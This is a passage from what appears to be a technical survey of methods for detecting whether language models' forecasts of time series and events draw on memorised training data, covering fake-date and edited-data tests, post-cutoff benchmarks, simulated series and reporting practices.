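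The models' explanations did not reliably show whether memory was still helping. Kimi-K2 often mentioned forbidden events, but DeepSeek's arguments for the 2008 forecasts usually seemed sensible and did not always refer to real events of the time. Only the comparison with the fake date gave a reason to doubt them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) analyzes explanations more systematically. It splits them into separate claims, works out when each became known, and estimates how much each leaked claim affected the forecast. This method can identify a leak only if the model states it in its explanation.

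In another version of the test, Eliseev and Seleznev let the models use knowledge up to the real date of the figures, as most backtests do. All three failed again. This failure is harder to interpret because the real date gives the model legitimate context. A forecaster in May 2021 could use the pandemic to explain the figures, but not if the same figures were dated 2030. However, some forecasts also used information from after the real date. With data up to August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

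A model can also fail because it is sensitive to dates in general. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the date up to 2035 while allowing the models to use almost everything they knew. Most forecasts changed little, but some of Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. Qwen3 still failed when they avoided this problem by using the same month in the real and fake dates. For a series with a steady trend, such as CO2, the fake date can also affect the result by making the values implausible.

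The test compares forecasts with each other, not with the truth, so a failure does not show that memory improved them. The evaluator should also check whether the real-date forecasts were more accurate. A pass does not rule out memory either, since a model could use the same forbidden information with both dates.

### Changing the data

An edited-data test is more direct, because it makes the data in the prompt disagree with the real history. Suppose the model gets CO2 records up to February 2025 and has to forecast May. The February value was 2.7 ppm above that of February 2024. The evaluator can replace the last several months with a path that ends 1.5 ppm or 4.0 ppm above the February 2024 value instead. The path should be plausible, with no jump where the edited values begin. Choosing the direction and size of the edit at random ensures that it is unrelated to what really happened.

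The evaluator then fits the equation

forecast = *a* + *b* × data-only forecast + *c* × true value

over many prompts. The data-only forecast comes from a method that uses only the edited data. For CO2, this could be the previous year's value for the target month plus the latest yearly rise. A model that follows the data has a *b* near 1 and a *c* near 0, and a model that copies its memory has the reverse. If the held-out value is interpolated, the true value in the equation is the interpolated one, so *c* also reflects a model that recalls the neighbouring records and calculates the answer from them.

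The example below uses real CO2 values but invented forecasts. All figures are rises in ppm over the same month of the previous year, which removes the seasonal cycle.

| Target date | True rise | Data-only forecast | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| May 2025 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

For each target date, raising the data-only forecast by 2.5 ppm raises the model's forecast by 1.8 ppm, so *b* = 1.8/2.5 = 0.72. When the edited rise is the same, the model's forecasts for May are 0.4 ppm higher than those for December, and the true values differ by 1.3 ppm, so *c* = 0.4/1.3 = 0.31. The model's forecasts mostly follow the data but also seem to reflect memory of the true values.

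Four forecasts are far too few for a real test. The standard error of *c* is roughly the typical size of the unexplained variation in the forecasts, divided by the standard deviation of the true values and by the square root of the number of forecasts. In 2025, the true yearly rises had a standard deviation of about 0.5 ppm. If the unexplained variation is also 0.5 ppm, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 independent forecasts.

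A low *b* can occur without recall. A good forecaster might think that a rise of 4.0 ppm is unlikely to last and forecast something closer to the usual 2.5 ppm. This lowers *b* but does not make the forecasts track the true values, so *c* is the better indicator. But *c* can also be above zero without recall if the data-only method misses something useful, such as a pattern in the unedited months that helps predict the real outcome. Fitting the same equation to forecasts from a good statistical method, which cannot remember anything, shows how large *c* might be for this reason.

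The most serious limitation is that a model may treat edited data differently from real data. If the prompt contradicts its memory, it may treat the scenario as hypothetical and follow the prompt. The original data doesn't contradict its memory, so it may use what it remembers. A *c* near zero therefore shows that the model can forecast from the data, but not that it did so in the original test. Smaller edits are harder to notice but require more forecasts.

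### Removing what the model recalls

Rather than test for recall, an evaluator can try to subtract it. *Recall Residualisation* proposes asking the model for each value directly, then fitting

forecast = *a* + *b* × recalled value + *e*

over all the dates. The residual *e* is the part of the forecast that the recalled values do not explain, and its correlation with the true values is the corrected measure of skill. In 20 combinations of five models and four public benchmarks, the correlation between forecasts and true values was as high as 0.93 before the correction and at most 0.17 after it. The method attributed at least 97% of the apparent skill to recall in 19 of the 20 combinations.

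The correction is too harsh for a model with a good memory, though. Let *r* be the correlation between the recalled and the true values. Recall then accounts for a share *r*² of the variance of the true values, and the residual can be related only to the rest. Its correlation with the true values can therefore never exceed

√(1 − *r*²).

For *r* = 0.99, which *NumLeak* reports for some models and series, the limit is 0.14. A forecaster that never used its memory would be subject to the same limit. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values, and its forecasting errors have nothing to do with its recall errors. Its forecasts then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 with the recalled values, and the corrected skill is

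(0.8 − 0.792 × 0.99) / √(1 − 0.792²) = 0.03.

The correction would remove almost all of an accurate forecaster's skill, because an accurate forecast and an accurate memory both resemble the truth. Any skill that remains after the correction is good evidence of forecasting ability, but a result of no remaining skill doesn't show whether the model copied its memory or forecast well. The audit of consumer-confidence forecasts avoided this problem by looking only for the errors in the model's memory.

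A separate result in *Recall Residualisation* is more persuasive. Models built for forecasting and given only the past numbers did about as well on the same months as a simple formula based on the previous value. If the numbers allow no better forecast, a much higher score from a language model given the series' name and date probably comes from memory.

### An audit that combined several checks

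Each check misses some things, so it helps to run several on the same forecasts. Fezzi (2026) did this in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* for forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. Four models made forecasts for 675 past trials from a description of each trial's design.

The audit began with the data in the prompt. The public registry lists the number of patients in each trial. Once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.755, while the planned number alone did not help predict it. Fezzi therefore removed the number of patients for the main comparisons.

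The audit tested recognition by giving the models each trial's design without the title or registration number and asking which trial it was. All four claimed to recognise at least 89% of the trials, but such claims are weak evidence, as *FinDendro* also found for models' reports of their own knowledge. Giving the exact eight-digit registration number is much better evidence, because a model could not guess it. In another check, the models got only the registration number and title, and could use anything they remembered. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the AUC for 136 other trials whose final status appeared in the registry after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of 1 December 2025.

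| Model | Gave the exact number | AUC from the design | AUC from number and title | AUC on later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Once the models knew which trial it was, seeing the rest of the design did not measurably improve their forecasts, so their scores on past trials are poor evidence that they can judge a design. An evaluator of numerical forecasts can run the same check by giving the model the name and date of the series but no data. If these forecasts are as good as the ones made with the data, the test has not measured the model's use of the data.

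The lower scores on later trials could mean that memory no longer helped the models or that those trials were harder to predict. To separate these explanations, Fezzi compared models with different training cutoffs. Claude's training continued until June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the later trials that GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's advantage, that advantage should have been largest on those 93 trials. Claude's AUC was only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5's there, but 0.24 higher on 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen.

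This suggests that memory was not the reason Claude did better, but the 0.24 is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early. Recall could still have raised either model's score, since the comparison concerns only the difference between them. Together, the checks support only the conclusion that the scores on past trials are too high to take at face value and that Claude and GPT-5.5 still have some skill on later ones.

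### When a check finds nothing

A positive result from a recall probe is strong evidence of memorization, because a model cannot produce dozens of exact values by luck. A negative result is much weaker evidence against it because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a model may have memorized a dataset that no one has yet managed to extract with a prompt.

One reason is that models often decline to answer. In *MacroLens* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Llama-4 Scout declined all 200 questions about the closing price of a share on a given day. Zero correct answers out of 200 implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 3/200, or 1.5%. But this limit applies only to that wording of the question, and the refusals don't show whether the models had memorized any of the prices.

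Small changes to the prompt can have a large effect on how much a model recalls. In *NumLeak*, a single introductory line stopped 99.8% of attempts to get models to recall values. The line did not change what the models had stored, so another prompt might still retrieve it. *ExAnte* (2025) tested whether models revealed information from after a stated cutoff. With a plain question, Claude and GPT-4o did so in 64% to 84% of cases, and the rate was lowest when the prompt made them check their own answers. An evaluator who tries only a cautious prompt could therefore greatly underestimate recall.

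The type of question also affects whether a probe detects memory. According to *Distributional Readout*, models that accurately recall the values of a series may be unable to identify which of two dates had the higher value unless both values are in the prompt, so a probe that asks only for comparisons would miss this memory. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), models correctly answered 85% of questions about share prices on particular days and 93% of questions about how prices had reacted to events. Asking only for exact values may therefore miss memories of events that would still improve a forecast.

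A comparison of forecasts can miss an effect of memory because it has too little data. Arunkumar and colleagues forecast US GDP growth using language models' readings of Federal Reserve documents. Models that could have known the outcomes reduced the error by at most 3.4% compared with models that could not. With 150 forecasts covering only 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13% or more. The sign of the difference also depended on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021. Memory might therefore have had no effect, or it might have changed the error by several per cent.

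An evaluator can make a negative result more informative by including values that the model almost certainly remembers, such as US unemployment in the 2010s. If a probe fails to recover even those, its failure on the held-out values means very little. If it recovers them easily but not the held-out values, the model is less likely to remember the held-out values. The other checks can be tested in the same way. For an edited-data test, the evaluator can ask the model to answer from memory in some of the prompts and confirm that *c* rises. Asking each question in several ways, including as multiple choice and with part of the series in the prompt, also gives the evaluator more chances to detect what the model remembers.

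## Altered, unaltered, later and simulated data compared

An evaluator who suspects that a model remembers a public series can alter it, use it as published and accept the risk, wait for data from after the training cutoff, or simulate new series. In the table, "altered" means random dates with interpolated held-out values.

| Test data | Protection from recall | Realism | Sample size | Speed | Comparing models |
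|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered public series | Weak | High | Large | Immediate | Easy, but favours the better memory |
| Altered public series | Partial | Fairly high, with smoothed answers | Large | Immediate | Easy, with a smaller bias of the same kind |
| Data from after the cutoff | Strong | High | Small | Months of waiting | Only on dates after the latest cutoff |
| Simulated series | Strong | Low to moderate | Unlimited | Immediate | Easy |

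### Unaltered public series

Published series let anyone repeat a test and compare the result with earlier scores. The best measurements of how much contamination raises these scores come from time series foundation models, which learn from large collections of series instead of text. Some developers publish the training data, so researchers can check what a model was trained on.

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied daily records from US rain gauges. They checked day by day and confirmed that the training files of Amazon's Chronos contained 299 of their test windows. They compared these with 300 windows from the same years at nearby gauges whose records were apparently not in the files. In each window, Chronos received 512 days of data and forecast the next 64.

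Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five other models that had probably seen none of the gauges also did worse on that group, so its rainfall was harder to predict. After allowing for this, Yang and colleagues concluded that training on a gauge's own record gave Chronos an advantage of at most 5% to 6% of the training loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the true values. An advantage of 5% would mean giving the true values about 10% more probability. The study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5% or more, so the limit of 5% to 6% depends partly on the observed difference having been a disadvantage.

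Mean absolute error was not the main measure because it hardly varied between models. About 73% of days were dry, so every model's median forecast was zero on most days. Mean absolute error would reveal a model that had memorized each day's rainfall, but it could miss a smaller benefit from memory.

Yang and colleagues tested when memory would help by adding rainfall windows to the training data of six models and training them further. Five of the models fitted an exact copy noticeably better after training on it between 8 and 80 times. The sixth, a small version of Moirai, showed no noticeable improvement even after 320 times. In Chronos's original training, each day of a gauge's record appeared only about once.

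This result is reassuring about obscure series but not about famous ones. News articles, reports and data tables repeat the US unemployment rate for a given month many times, and GPT-4o could state it almost exactly. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which including a test set just once in the training data measurably improved language models' fit to that test set. For tests on unaltered data, obscure series such as rain gauge readings are therefore a better choice than national statistics.

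Finding data that no model has trained on is difficult. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 models. Only 6% of 401 datasets had not been used to train or fine-tune any of them. Comparing dataset names is not enough, because the same electricity data appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. For most language models, evaluators cannot even compare names.

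Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, drawn from government portals, companies, universities, public repositories and forecasting competitions. Using such datasets is a sensible compromise for models that train on standard collections of time series. It protects less well against recall by a language model, which may have trained on data from a government portal that no forecasting researcher had used. Data that a company has never published is safer, at least until the benchmark releases it.

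### Shocks that several series share

A model can also forecast a series more accurately after training on related series from the test period, even if it has never seen the series itself. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid that kept the metro's passenger numbers out of training and used them as the test. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those data continued through it.

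Nearly all the training series in that experiment resembled the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a training set in which few did. They trained a small model on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices such as Germany's DAX, and had it forecast the US S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, which covers the pandemic crash, the average error was 217 without the 2020 stock data and 190 with it, and the version with it did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the test period the errors were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3.

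The gain during the crash may not all be leakage. The second version was trained on data from seven markets as they fell and partly recovered, so it may also have learned something general about crashes that would help it forecast a future one. The experiment does not separate the effect of that general learning from the effect of information about early 2020 itself.

Altering the held-out series does little to stop a model from using what it remembers about related series. If an evaluator interpolated US unemployment between the April and May 2020 surveys, a model that remembered what happened to Canadian jobs that spring would still have an advantage. Meyer and colleagues also argue that versions of one series at different frequencies are not independent, so training on one and testing on another is leakage. By that standard, a value interpolated between two published monthly records is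 not new data.

Their remedy is to test every model only on dates after the latest training data of any model compared. This prevents indirect leakage, because no related series in the training data extends into the test period.

### Forecasting before the figure exists

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Their benchmark, LiveMacroEval, covers sixteen US indicators, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. Four language models with web search estimated each figure every hour, from the last week of the month being estimated until the official release. Economists call an estimate for a current or just-completed period a nowcast. The test covered November 2025 to March 2026. When the researchers let the models continue for five days after a release, the estimates moved to the published figure, so a test that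 closed even slightly late would have measured the models' ability to look up the answer.

The main score compares the models with the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. For each release, the surprise *S* is the published figure minus that median, divided by a typical surprise for the indicator. Zhao and colleagues estimated from past data how much US share prices move in response:

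*r* = *β* × *S* + *u*,

where *r* is the share-price return from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after, and *u* is everything else that moves prices. A model's nowcast implies a surprise of its own and therefore a predicted return. If *A* is the sum of squared errors when the predicted return is always zero, as the economists' median implies, and *B* is the sum for the model, then

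score = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*).

A score of zero means a model did as well as the professionals. GPT-5 tied with them, scoring +0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger of two Qwen3 models scored somewhat lower but beat ARIMA, a standard statistical method that uses only the series' own past values. The smaller Qwen3 model matched ARIMA. The models did better than the professionals on production and housing, and worse on inflation.

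This scoring usefully weights indicators by their economic importance, but it compresses differences in skill. If surprises explain 20% of the variation in returns, a perfect set of nowcasts would remove only that 20% and would score (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.11. Nowcasts can therefore differ noticeably in accuracy and still all score near zero.

The test also had few outcomes. The models produced hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but sixteen indicators over five months give at most about 80 releases to score them against. For the benchmark's second score, which is based on simulated bets, GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on GDP in the March window, and all of them depended on the same published figure. More frequent forecasts show how a model responds to news, but they do not make a lucky result less likely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of releases is unavoidable in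 a live test.

LiveMacroEval measures a whole system, including its ability to search for information. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team in which separate agents did the research and checked it. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. The single agent predicted surprises that were too large and got their direction right only 38% of the time. The team predicted smaller surprises and got the direction right 54% of the time. Testing the whole system is useful for deciding how to use a model, but it makes it harder to tell how well a model reads a table of past values, because the models chose their own data.

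### Why scores change after a cutoff

Later data can also help estimate how much memory contributed to earlier scores. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduced TimesX, a benchmark that pairs real series with news and other text. Its developers can rerun the data collection as new models appear. According to *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues, 2026), the TimesX results show that language models' errors rise markedly on periods after their cutoffs.

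But such a rise may have other causes. Yang and colleagues had a third group of rain-gauge windows, from June 2024 onward, which Chronos could not have seen. Chronos forecast these more accurately than the older windows from the same gauges, by about twice the difference between the two older groups. A simple description of the rainfall, calculated without any model, was also enough to distinguish the periods. An evaluator who compared only old and new rainfall might conclude that training on a record makes forecasts worse.

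A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco handles this better by including a second forecaster. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. From May 2024 to June 2025, they asked every hour, before the figures existed. For earlier dates, they asked in retrospect and told the model to use only information available at the time. The table compares the model's mean squared errors for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily nowcasts.

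| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| May 2023 to April 2024, after the cutoff but in retrospect | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2025, in real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in real time because inflation had become much steadier, but its accuracy had fallen further behind the Cleveland Fed's. It also got the direction of the monthly change wrong 24% of the time before the cutoff and 54% of the time in real time.

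Recall probably explains some of this loss. When the prompt gave a date in May 2021 and asked for inflation in May 2022, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the true figure was 8.53%.

But after its cutoff, the model lacked recent data as well as memory of the answers. The prompt contained no inflation data and the model had no web access, so in June 2025 it had to estimate current inflation from information that was more than a year old, while the Cleveland Fed had up-to-date figures. A human forecaster would also do badly under those conditions. The comparison would have come closer to isolating recall if the prompt had included the latest published values. Numerical tests that put all the data in the prompt avoid this problem.

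OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff as April 2023 when it announced the model, but as December 2023 in later documentation. Alam and colleagues used the earlier date, so some of the months in the second row may have been in the training data. The real-time forecasts do not depend on either date.

### Fewer usable months for newer models

A test on later data can use only the months between the model's cutoff and the latest published data, less any safety margin. Mombaerts and colleagues extended the TimesX data to March 2026. That left 27 months for testing Llama 3.3, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and at most seven for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a cutoff of August 2025.

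A monthly series offers very few months to test the newest models on. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in Fezzi's audit of cancer-trial forecasts, trained on data up to June 2026. In December 2026 the latest monthly CO2 record is for November, so there are five later records. With a three-month horizon and no forecast origin earlier than June, an evaluator can ask about only September, October and November. The three forecast periods also overlap. A comparison that includes Opus 5.5 has to apply the same limit to every other model, even one with years of records after its own training data ends.

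Testing on more series gives more questions, but they all come from the same few months. Mombaerts and colleagues used 249 test windows of search interest, exchange rates and commodity prices, with forecast origins between September 2025 and March 2026. The two language models each had an average error of 1.043, after dividing each error by the series' typical change. Repeating earlier seasonal values gave an average error of 1.115, and the best foundation model had 0.898.

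Those scores also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included about 900 words of general forecasting advice, Llama's error fell to 0.776, well below that of any foundation model. A model may therefore do poorly on later data because the prompt failed to bring out its skill, rather than because its earlier good results came from memory. Claude Opus 5 wrote the advice, and its cutoff did not need to precede the test data. Mombaerts and colleagues told it to write only general rules and checked that the advice contained no later dates, values or events. Without such checks, advice from a model with a late cutoff could give an older model information from after its own cutoff.

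### Simulated series with a known best forecast

Simulated data requires no waiting, and a model cannot recall it from training because the values did not exist until the evaluator generated them. The evaluator can also calculate the lowest possible expected error, which is unknown for a real series. Suppose a simulated series has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the last value shown is 2, and its correlation with the next value is 0.8. If the values follow a normal distribution and only the last one is known, the best forecast is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its expected squared error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and no forecaster can do better on average.

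A Gaussian process extends the same idea to a whole curve. A function called a kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two dates. One common kernel is

*k*(*t*, *t*′) = exp(−(*t* − *t*′)² / 2*ℓ*²),

which makes values at nearby dates similar. A larger *ℓ* gives a smoother curve. Other kernels produce repeating cycles, straight trends or rougher curves.

*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* uses series generated from six kernels. With Gruver and colleagues' digit strings and no added noise, GPT-3.5 had a lower mean absolute error than ARIMA on all six. Its errors ranged from 0.089 to 0.119, and ARIMA's from 0.114 to 0.171. Adding noise reduced GPT-3.5's errors further. The paper concludes that language models' success at forecasting does not necessarily come from memorization.

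That conclusion is fair, since GPT-3.5 could not have seen these patterns and so clearly had some skill at continuing them. It may still have used memory on the famous series in other benchmarks. The neural networks in the comparison had errors of about 0.75 to 1.14, so they were not hard to beat. The comparison would have been more informative if it had included the best possible forecast, which the evaluator can calculate from the kernel.

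Simulated values can be new even when a model's training data describes the process that generates them. For example, the data may include textbook accounts of how epidemics spread or the rules of a simulated game. This gives the model general knowledge rather than the answers, but it still matters if the evaluator wants to test the model on patterns absent from its training data. Published simulated series can also enter the training data of later models, so the evaluator should generate a new set for each test.

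### Game worlds and epidemics

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used simulation to find a weakness that many forecasting tests would miss. Their Forecasting Research Institute study tested up to 30 models at a time, mostly ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with an index of performance on general benchmarks and calculated its rank correlation with forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 means that ranking the models by capability and by accuracy gives the same order, and −1 means that one order is the exact reverse of the other.

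The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build competing empires. Each model read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury, population and territory. It gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th, and Merrill and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). More capable models did better at the shortest horizon, where the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67. They did worse at the longest, where it was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often fell, and positive for the number of technologies and the overall score, which seldom or never fell.

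To find out why, they simulated epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who have it (*I*) and those who have recovered. Each day,

new infections = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N*,

where *β* is the rate of transmission. With few people infected at first, cases grow roughly exponentially. At a random date from day 70 to day 149, a public-health measure cut *β* by 30% to 70%. The language models saw 60 unlabelled daily values and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation with capability was −0.62. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, it was +0.61.

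More capable models had detected the accelerating growth, and their forecasts included the possibility of much more of it. Their 90th percentiles rose steeply while their 10th percentiles hardly changed. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far from the outcome.

The effect also appeared in real data that the models saw only as numbers. The last column of the table shows how the correlation changed when the prompt identified the series. The set of models varied slightly between tests.

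| Series | Correlation, numbers only | Change when identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.49 | +0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2006 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 | +0.36 |

Recall does not explain the negative correlations, because better memory should have helped the more capable models. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken, so these results do not show how often the problem would occur in practice. The measles data are better evidence of that because they include all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season, both mild and severe. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect.

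Training models to follow instructions may be part of the cause. Merrill and colleagues used simulated epidemics to compare versions of Llama 3.1 with and without this training. At 210 days, the training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It had little effect on series with straight-line growth.

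### What a score for the tails adds

Many forecasting benchmarks score only predictions of whether a value will exceed a threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance of more than 150 cases, but one puts the 90th percentile at 300 and the other at 3,000. If there turn out to be 100 cases, both get the same score on the threshold question. The CRPS also depends on how far their high estimates overshoot. At the 90th percentile, the standard penalty for an estimate that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 20 for the first forecaster and 290 for the second.

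On the measles data, the more capable models did worse on the CRPS at 16 weeks, with a correlation of −0.40. But they did better on yes-or-no questions at all nine thresholds that Merrill and colleagues tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their CRPS was worse because some of their high estimates were far above those thresholds. Five models had average scores above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, so a few very large overestimates can dominate the result.

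At 16 weeks, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. Most ranges were too low, but those of the more capable models were less so, which means these models were not simply worse at forecasting epidemics. Which model is preferable depends on whether extreme overestimates would do much harm. An evaluator should report both kinds of score, particularly for a series that can grow quickly and then collapse.

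### Useful knowledge or memory of the outcome?

More capable models did worse on the COVID-19 data when given only the numbers (a correlation of −0.49 between capability and performance), but better when also given the country and start date (+0.39). One explanation is general knowledge. Someone who knows that the numbers are cases of an infectious disease can expect people and governments to respond and the wave to end. This knowledge would also help in a future epidemic, so a forecasting test should allow it.

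But a country and a date in 2020 also identify a particular wave of COVID-19. A model may remember the number of cases, the week of the peak or the start of a lockdown, none of which a forecaster at the time could have known. Similarly, a model given a named US city's house prices up to December 2005 may predict a fall from general knowledge of housing bubbles or from memory of the 2008 crash.

The measles data offer some evidence that general knowledge helps forecasting. In one version of the prompt, the series was described only as tracking a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, state or year. This changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, so a general description can remove much of the disadvantage. Merrill and colleagues did not try such a description on COVID-19, so how much came from recall there is unknown.

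An evaluator could separate legitimate knowledge from memory of the period by giving the general description first, then adding the country and finally the date. A gain that came mostly with the description would probably reflect legitimate knowledge, while one that came only with the date would more likely reflect memory of the period. A false date and a recall probe for the later case numbers would provide further evidence. The evaluator should also report the errors, because a rank correlation can rise when the more capable models improve or when the others get worse.

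Naming the country made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each economy at the time, and 46 of 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. Relevant knowledge may therefore fail to improve a forecast. The questions did not test whether the models knew later price levels, so the result does not show that they remembered the outcomes and ignored them. When told only the general type of series, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of Brazil in the late 1980s that hyperinflation "could also stabilize", but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

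### Choosing between them

Simulated series are the best starting point for testing how well a model uses the data it is shown. The evaluator can vary the trend, the noise or the timing of a break one at a time, and can sometimes calculate the best possible forecast. In the game benchmark described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), an evaluator can also change a saved game and continue both versions to test whether a model predicts the effect of the change.

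Simulation is especially useful for rare events. Real history happens only once, which gives little evidence of whether a forecast of 2% was right. A later paper on the benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), compares forecasts with estimates of the true probability. For instance, if the same game were continued 1,000 times, the standard error of an estimated 2% probability would be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.4 percentage points.

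However, a simulation contains only the patterns its designer included, while real series have revisions, unusual months and changes in measurement. Obscure real series without names or dates are a good second test of the same skill. Altered famous series can also be used, but their interpolated values are smoother than real readings, and the evaluator has to check whether the model recognises the series.

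To measure how accurate a model will be in real use, the evaluator should test it on data from after the cutoff and give it the same information and tools it would have in practice. The evaluator should not remove the series name or rescale the values, because a real user would supply the name and the original values. The small sample is an acceptable drawback, but a few quiet months of data cannot show how a model would handle a recession. Altered data from past recessions can add evidence on this, though a model may remember a recession even when it cannot recall the monthly figures.

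An evaluator can also run a language model on both altered past data and later data from the same series, and compare it with a statistical method that has no memory of either. If both forecasters do worse on the later data, that data was probably harder to predict, but if only the language model does worse, memory probably helped its score on the altered data. The comparison is only valid if the prompts contain equally recent data in both periods, which they did not in the inflation test of GPT-4 Turbo.

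## How published studies report their safeguards

Readers can judge a study's scores only by what it reports about memory. Li and colleagues, who measured how poorly models follow an instruction to ignore later events, also reviewed the safeguards in earlier studies of news forecasting. Some studies used only events from after the cutoff, while others used earlier events and relied on the instruction, mostly without checking that it worked. Several recent benchmarks had moved to future events without explaining why. Numerical studies vary just as much, and many of their safeguards depend partly on untested assumptions.

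### Arguments that recall is unlikely

Gruver and colleagues, who had GPT-3 continue strings of digits, gave two reasons for doubting that it had memorized their benchmark series, neither based on a measurement of what it had stored. The training data probably did not contain the values in the unusual format they used, with spaces between the digits. The series also probably did not appear often enough, since models memorize text more reliably when the training data repeat it.

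The argument from formatting is weak because a model can learn a fact in one format and use it in another. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorized tables that usually circulate as comma-separated files. When they rewrote each row as a sentence listing the columns and their values, GPT-4 still did better on the original data than on disguised versions. However, their prompts named the dataset, which makes recall easier than bare digits would. The argument from repetition is stronger for some series than for others. One of Gruver and colleagues' three benchmarks consists of eight series that come with a forecasting software package, so there may be many copies online.

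Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, made a similar argument about medical data. They asked a language model to estimate how strongly each measurement of a patient predicts a diagnosis, then used real cases to refine these estimates in a conventional statistical model. They compared this method with showing the language model some cases and having it predict others directly. Four of the six datasets were public, but the researchers expected memory to have little effect on the direct predictions, partly because they had picked rows at random and put the numbers on a common scale.

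Random draws and rescaling resemble safeguards for public series and have the same limits. A random draw does not help if the model has memorized the whole table, and rescaling a column keeps its pattern.

### A completion test

Capstick and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5's memory directly, using two of Bordt and colleagues' methods. In one, they showed it the start of a data file and asked it to continue. In the other, they showed it ten consecutive rows from elsewhere in the file and asked for the next row. They did this 25 times per dataset. The score is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the answer, divided by the length of the text, so 0 is an exact match.

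| Dataset | Start of the file | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Breast cancer | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Diabetes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Hypothyroid | 0.22 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5 reproduced the start of two files exactly. It scored 0.70 on the start of an artificial dataset that it could not have seen. Because it did not reproduce the random rows, Capstick and colleagues inferred that it had not memorized the datasets as a whole.

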